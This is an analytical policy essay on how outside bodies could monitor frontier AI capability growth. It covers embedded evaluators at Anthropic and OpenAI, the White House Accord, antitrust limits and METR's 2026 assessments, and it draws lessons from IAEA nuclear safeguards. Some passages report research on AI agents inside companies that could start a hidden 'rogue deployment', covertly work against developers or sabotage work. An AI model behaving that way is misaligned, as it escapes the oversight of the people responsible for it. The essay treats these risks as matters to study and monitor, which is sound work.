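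Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, did little to recommend the idea. Anthropic said that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work and that Anthropic would fund it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture clearly does.

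On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has since used this access to assess the pace of Anthropic's research.

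Most evaluators will get less access than METR under the three tiers Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. So far, only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because, unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its inspectors or end the arrangement.

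OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems awaits agreement on its scope.
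- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended), and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers examine what happens inside models during training. Those researchers are also the main audience for its findings.

These are credible organisations with worthwhile projects, but they have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones'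 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Some of the publication terms are reasonable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

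Employees may be reluctant to talk to assessors anyway. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, colleagues who believe Balesni's account will be more hesitant to volunteer information to an assessor.

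The larger problem for tracking growth is that all four projects concern alignment and safeguards, and none examines how quickly OpenAI's models are improving. METR now works with both companies and could in principle apply the same measure to both. But because each company negotiated its own terms, METR has broad access at Anthropic and access to only a single training run at OpenAI. If the companies had agreed on a common scope in September, they would now have the beginnings of a joint monitoring system.

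### The White House Accord

Unlike Altman's promise, which concerned one company, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers six. Their executives signed the one-page document with President Trump on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and a team that makes sure the controls work. An independent external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

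The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. A signatory that left would face embarrassment and might annoy the president, which could matter to a company that sells to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also investigate, especially if the company had advertised its audits and then quietly dropped them. The FTC is already examining several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

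For two months the Accord had no public timetable. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

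The White House announcement named no auditors. OpenAI comes closest to having some. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which the company says its four assessors support its commitments under the Accord. It is debatable whether they count as auditors, because an auditor normally checks a company's controls against a standard that somebody else wrote, and the minimum standards aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Companies will therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled what an audit should cover.

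Those audits will check whether controls work, not how fast models improve. The Accord's most useful promise for monitoring is that the signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards". These standards could include a common capability test, run every quarter on each company's best internal model. So far, the companies have accepted dates only for internal controls, auditors and board meetings.

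### Why companies hold back, and what a third party would change

Axios compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The companies might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but one that slowed down alone could lose the market. Companies face a milder version of the same problem in reporting growth figures.

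Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to report accurate figures about their internal models. Every report gives each company 2 points, because it makes a dangerous acceleration easier to spot. But the company that files it also loses 3 points, because its rival learns from the figures. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell shows A's points, then B's.

| Open reporting | B reports | B withholds |
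|---|---|---|
| A reports | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A withholds | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is one point better off withholding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have had a point if neither had withheld.

Now suppose the companies send their figures to a trusted third party that publishes only aggregates. Each learns much less about its rival, so the disadvantage of reporting falls to, say, 1 point.

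| Reporting through a third party | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A withholds | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company is now better off reporting, whether or not the other does. American nuclear operators have used a similar arrangement for decades, sending safety data to an institute they fund themselves.

The scheme would need more than two members, because if the third party published the average of two figures, each company could work out the other's figure from its own. The third party would also have to verify the figures it received, since a company that wanted to hide its lead could report a falsely low one.

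An average can hide one company's acceleration, so the third party could also publish how many members had exceeded an agreed rate of growth, without naming them. Reporting that one of six had done so would be enough to alert a government, although rivals would try to guess which one.

The calculation also depends on what governments do with the results. OpenAI briefed the White House on GPT-5.6 and then had to limit the model's release. If companies expected a similar response to their growth figures, the cost of reporting might rise by 2 points, back to 3. The first table would then apply again, even with a perfectly trustworthy third party.

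### What competition law allows

An agreement among AI companies has to be legal, even if it suits all of them. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter as a sign of earlier coordination. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

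The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who publicly praise a rival's essay haven't necessarily made one. If the companies did agree to slow down, they would have a serious problem, because American courts usually rule agreements between rivals to restrict output illegal without considering whether the agreements did any good.

Courts treat exchanges of information more leniently and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The most important factors are how recent and specific the information is. Warnings about a security flaw or a new way to bypass safeguards carry little risk, as do figures that are already public. One company's current results on an unreleased model, its launch date or its plans for computing power are much riskier to share, because rivals could use them to avoid competing.

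A third party that publishes aggregates would help here too. In guidance for health care that other industries also relied on, the US antitrust agencies used to say they would not normally challenge a survey of prices and costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so companies can no longer rely on it, but cautious lawyers would probably still ask for similar conditions. Frontier developers would struggle to meet them because there are barely enough developers to combine, and because three-month-old data would be out of date when, at recent rates, the time horizon grows about 1.7-fold in that period.

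European law also prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition, and the EU's highest court has held that a single exchange of information can be enough. Companies can defend an agreement that promotes technical progress if it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit and restricts competition no more than necessary. An EU regulation also exempts some joint research. Its reasoning, which Felstead quotes, is that cooperation works best when partners bring complementary skills. But competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading developers would probably exceed that.

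Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. In his September essay Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Felstead prefers more general legislation, modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research and supported by guidance from regulators. A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would be quicker, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, and only Congress could reliably protect the companies from such suits.

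Congress should keep that protection narrow. A law could exempt developers when they send specified capability and automation figures to an independent body, but not when they make agreements on prices, release dates or the pace of development. Companies may one day need permission to coordinate the pace of development, but monitoring doesn't require it, and a bill that combined the two would be much harder to pass. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has already warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that create a "moat" against competitors.

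### Is a pact worth having?

The best argument for a pact is speed. METR's staff were inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI signed with its assessors after 65 days. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had not received a vote by the end of November. When a test becomes too easy, developers' own experts can also replace it without waiting for a law to be amended. And a pact can cover companies in different countries more easily than a law can. The Seoul signatories included companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, whereas Congress can't order a Chinese laboratory to report anything.

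The later agreements do not have that reach. All six signatories of the Accord are American, and major companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This objection is much weaker against monitoring, because American companies would give up little by measuring their progress even if Chinese companies did not. But governments would still lack comparable figures for Chinese companies' internal models.

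Selective disclosure is the more serious problem, because it affects the members themselves. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that number yet. If it is roughly right, OpenAI had many more incidents to report than the public had heard about, and a pact that let each member choose what to report would probably have missed most of them. Requiring members to report specified figures on set dates would leave them less discretion.

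Critics also suspect the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's safety proposals would burden his competitors, particularly those that release open models. That is a fair worry about giving a government power to block releases, which Amodei also wants, but a weak objection to reporting a few numbers, which even a small laboratory could afford. Members are more likely to serve their own interests by favouring tests that suit their models, or by citing their voluntary scheme when lobbying against a compulsory one.

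Members of a pact could still leave at any time, and the third party couldn't prevent this. But the members could authorise the third party in advance to announce within a few days that a company had stopped reporting. Governments would then know which company to question.

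## METR's 2026 assessments with access to company data

METR already does some of what such a third party would do. In 2026 it twice obtained data that frontier developers normally keep private. In the spring it examined the best internal models of four competing companies, and from August to October it studied how fast one of them, Anthropic, was improving its models. The Anthropic study is the closest anyone outside a developer has come to monitoring capability growth.

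### Four companies in one report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR would assess each company as a whole instead of a single model, repeat the assessments periodically, and combine them into public reports on the industry. It planned to use capability tests of the most advanced models and information requested from the companies.

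METR ran a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used, monitored and controlled AI agents internally.

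METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity, asking which harmful actions the agents could take and why they might try. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

This assessment covered risk during one month, so it couldn't show how fast capabilities were growing. But it showed that four rival companies would give the same assessor access to their best internal models at the same time, which none of the industry's agreements has achieved. If METR ran the same capability tests at all four companies every quarter, governments would have the comparable figures they now lack.

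They would also need the figures sooner. METR published the report on 19 May, about two months after the assessment window closed. If time horizons double every four months, they grew about 1.4-fold in those two months.

METR protected the companies' secrets by writing a private report for each one. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers seem to have lost little, because METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But all four companies took part voluntarily. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, secureainow's response to the report, asks Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory, which would at least prevent a company from dropping out before the next report.

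### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR had also begun checking companies' reports about themselves. On 8 May it published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought the report hadn't established it.

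Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A model that doubled the pace of research while people remained in charge might not have caused concern under Anthropic's reasoning. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

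METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated a field in-house might not announce it.

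METR wrote its review after reading a draft of an internal Anthropic review and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR published two versions. In the original, it judged the report as first received, and in the update, it took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the original to readers, which is good practice for any assessor because a company has less reason to avoid mistakes if it can fix them before the criticism appears.

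### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied the question that Anthropic had neglected in its February report. McCandlish says that Anthropic began arranging the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the embedded evaluators it announced in October.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow things down. It got most of the data it asked for. METR's summary, which thezvi reproduces, lists several kinds:

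- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them;
- the history of improvements in training methods, and of how efficiently Anthropic used its chips and data;
- training compute in many areas of the company's work;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helped;
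- internal documents on research contributions that AI had made autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed in advance on a wide scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few other cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. These researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work.

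That help probably made the study possible in eleven weeks, but it also meant that employees of the company under assessment prepared some of the evidence. Financial auditors face a similar problem, so they trace a sample of figures back to the original records. Anyone regularly monitoring AI companies would need to do the same.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

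Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates the method with invented figures. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30, the rate would have doubled. On that baseline, METR's estimate would mean a rise of 28.5 points a year, with an interval of 22.5 to 42.

METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than METR's confidence interval, which makes sense because the interval covers only the errors the statistical model accounts for. Thomas notes that the estimate also moved outside the interval when METR tried other methods.

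One problem is the earlier rate used for comparison. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate in the example were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 28.5 points would be an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

METR's estimate is also limited to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower.

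Anthropic had published lower figures. The system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because METR had data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The Indian Express reports that METR knew these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all three were better than anything the public had seen.

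The move from 1.7 to 1.9 isn't very important in itself. In Thomas's example it would amount to three points a year, about half the uncertainty about a single recent model on Epoch's index. The internal models matter more because they add three data points on the steeper line, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and then went back to its old pace.

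Anyone who repeats the exercise should date every model by when its training ended. Mixing the release dates of old models with the training completion dates of new ones would make recent progress look faster than it was.

This still conflicts with Epoch AI's own index, which showed no recent speed-up as of August. Internal models could explain part of the difference, since Epoch can't test them. The two indices may also contain different benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation, but guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while harder mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more to a feedback loop in AI research. That is reasonable, but coding is also what Anthropic has most reason to train for, so its index may overstate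 the company's progress. Testing Models 2, 3 and 4 on Epoch's benchmarks would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

### How much of it was the AI?

Based on Anthropic's figures for training compute, METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic had already been using more computing power each year before October 2025, and that growth was part of the earlier pace, so compute could explain the extra speed only if it had started growing faster.

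This doesn't rule out Imas and Garicano's explanation, that spending and other inputs grew faster, because a company can spend more on researchers or small experiments without its training runs growing any faster. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. That argument works well against a single event but is weaker if a company keeps adding researchers and experiments faster than it used to. METR had headcount figures that could help settle this, but they aren't public.

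METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, though it stressed that the number was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.24 times.

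The timing supports a large role for AI now but not at the start. METR thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This is consistent with Anthropic's own ratings, in which Claude led less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026, four months after the trend changed. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

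In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

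The two figures are at least compatible. Suppose AI makes a share f of the research 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 55%. Employees could therefore be right about their own tasks while the company only doubled its pace, for instance because they still had to wait for experiments to finish. The polls would also fit a much smaller effect if staff were overestimating, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

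A better test would be for Anthropic to randomly assign some research projects to use only a model from a year earlier, then compare their progress with that of the other projects. A company competing with others will not want to slow down part of its research for months, but we would learn more from even a small trial than from another Slack poll. Until somebody runs one, the doubling is much better supported than the claim that AI caused most of it. McCandlish seems to hold a similar view, writing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

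If AI caused most of the acceleration, better models should speed up progress further unless a bottleneck prevents it. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

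### What the public didn't get to see

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments. Donations fund it, the Associated Press notes, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The access probably matters more than the tokens, because an assessor that depends on a company's invitation might soften its findings to be invited back. The record so far is reassuring, because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and the company still gave it access that August.

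Redaction is the bigger problem. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

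Earlier assessments had gone much better. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine people's work. For this review, METR read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions planned for the public version. The table compares the reviews and assessments in which METR used non-public material.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had access to | Redactions |
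|---|---|---|
| March: Anthropic's report on sabotage | The unredacted report and other materials | METR saw what Anthropic planned to remove |
| 8 May: Anthropic's February risk report | A draft internal review and answers to questions | Anthropic requested none for METR to comment on |
| 19 May: risks at four companies | Best internal models, with their reasoning, and information on their use | Nothing important to the conclusions, unless noted |
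| 5 November: acceleration at Anthropic | Scores, training data, compute, surveys and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

A plausible explanation for the difference is that a company might be able to build a better model if it learned how a rival doubled its pace, but not if it learned only that the rival's agents might misbehave. If so, assessments of capability growth will always be harder to publish than assessments of other risks.

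Anthropic's defence was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is partly a safety argument. McCandlish wrote that giving other developers a roadmap would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said METR had "complete independence" in forming its conclusions, and METR's willingness to contradict the company supports that claim.

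METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even people who had seen all the evidence found it hard to interpret. METR's team had some disagreements, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how the evidence fit together. A different assessor might have read the same 100 pages and settled on 1.4, or on 50% for AI's share. One reason to give METR's reading some extra weight is that, according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm what it already believed.

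A government could be the missing second reader. Thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see the full report. A subpoena would probably get it, but other developers would notice that Anthropic had let an assessor in and then received a legal demand. Anthropic would do better to send the report voluntarily to the British institute or to CAISSI, which already test its models in confidence. Anthropic's argument about helping competitors doesn't apply to either of them. The company might reasonably worry about Washington's response after what happened to Fable 5, and a promise that officials would use the report only to understand the pace of progress would make the request easier to accept.

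### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the company reaches the threshold when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and published its review in November alongside the larger study. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who had read only the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

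*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out a hint in the public report. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. That Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview suggests that the test is noisy or that the models were built for different purposes, so Model 2's higher score is suggestive at best. The public report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4, while METR's study came out a week after its staff finished their work.

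Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on what the threshold measures. METR describes the past year as roughly two years of progress at the historical pace, and METR's Cotra thinks the line "has already been crossed". Her reading is natural if the threshold measures the total pace. If it measures only the acceleration that AI causes, METR's 80% estimate puts Anthropic at about 1.7, slightly below it. The uncertainty in both numbers is far larger than the gap between them, so a company that wanted to postpone its safeguards could defend doing so for months. Anthropic would do better to begin its safeguards when the plausible range first includes the threshold, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 already does.

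80,000 Hours says the study changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further away. Thezvi had already expected something similar and changed position only slightly. Thezvi also quotes a forecast by Todd that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast extrapolates Anthropic's internal automation figures, which Claude models helped to rate, so it is a poor basis for predicting when this might happen, though still a good reason to keep measuring.

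McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover the speed of progress, new safety and security measures, and where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold. To resolve the disagreement with METR, Anthropic would have to specify in that analysis whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only AI's part, and give the growth rate both with and without the internal models.

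## Nuclear safeguards and the test-ban monitoring network

METR relied on Anthropic for the data in its study, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts with governments' reports on their own uranium and plutonium, then inspects their plants to check those reports. A separate network can detect a nuclear test without a report from the country that carries it out, because a large enough explosion shakes the ground on the other side of the world.

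### Counting uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each of these governments first declares its nuclear facilities, their layout and how much material they hold. It has to describe a new facility before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and put cameras.

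How much the IAEA checks depends on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a country could make one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear device, allowing for losses in manufacturing. An earlier IAEA glossary gives target times, called "timeliness goals", for detecting that a country has diverted that amount.

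| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
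| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals roughly match the time a country would need if it had everything else ready, and they can be longer where the agency has found no sign of undeclared work. An AI monitor could likewise set its reporting schedule by estimating how long a developer would need to get from a warning sign to a dangerous model.

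After the declaration comes material accounting. Operators measure everything that enters or leaves a defined area of the plant, and periodically count what is inside. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the stock they should have and the stock they find:

MUF = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − final count

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 1,050 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If its staff measure 246 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

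Some discrepancy is normal because scales are never exact and some plutonium sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.5% in a plant of this kind, or 5 kg on 1,000 kg of material. It usually sets its alarm so that a plant from which nothing has been diverted has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. Here that means a threshold of about 8.2 kg, so the missing 4 kg would not trigger the alarm.

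A theft of 8 kg, a full significant quantity, would also go undetected slightly more than half the time. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a theft of about 14.6 kg. The plant could improve detection by closing its accounts every six months. If that halved the error to 2.5 kg, inspectors would detect an 8 kg theft within one period about 94% of the time, but a theft spread over both periods would be harder to detect.

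Seals and cameras make up for some of this uncertainty. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors have less need to weigh the contents again, and a camera can show whether anyone has moved fuel since the last visit. Inspectors also compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, send samples to a laboratory, and check the operator's instruments. The glossary lists tricks they have to watch for, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A broken seal or a refusal of access may itself be an anomaly, so a government can't avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors out.

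The agency reports its conclusions each year to its 35-country Board of Governors. In June the EU (2026) noted that the agency had concluded in its latest report that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, and that it was still evaluating another 63. If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but neither the Board nor the inspectors can force a plant to open to inspectors.

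### When Iran shut the inspectors out

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Since then they have occasionally visited undamaged sites but have seen none of the bombed ones. A letter in July 2025 reminded Iran that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2025). In November 2026 the agency still hadn't made that check.

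Iran's unverified stockpile includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At that level it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This is consistent with agency head Rafael Grossi's estimate that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspectors have turned to commercial satellite images. The images showed regular traffic around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched material, but they can't show how much uranium is inside.

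In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November. Safeguards promptly alerted governments that they no longer knew where the uranium was, but could not restore inspectors' access.

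Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, although that doesn't prove the findings caused them. AI developers have had a similar but far milder worry since the delay of GPT-5.6.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. By the 1980s, IAEA inspectors were visiting its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they found no fuel missing. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in other buildings, some of them on the same site.

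The inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to reveal its weapons programmes. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The United States had used calutrons to make material for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned them as inefficient, and few foreign experts expected another country to revive them.

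Iraq's safeguards agreement already covered all its nuclear material, including any it had failed to declare. But the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and had little information that might have led it to others. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the history of safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to get better at checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model for an agreement that a country can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement.

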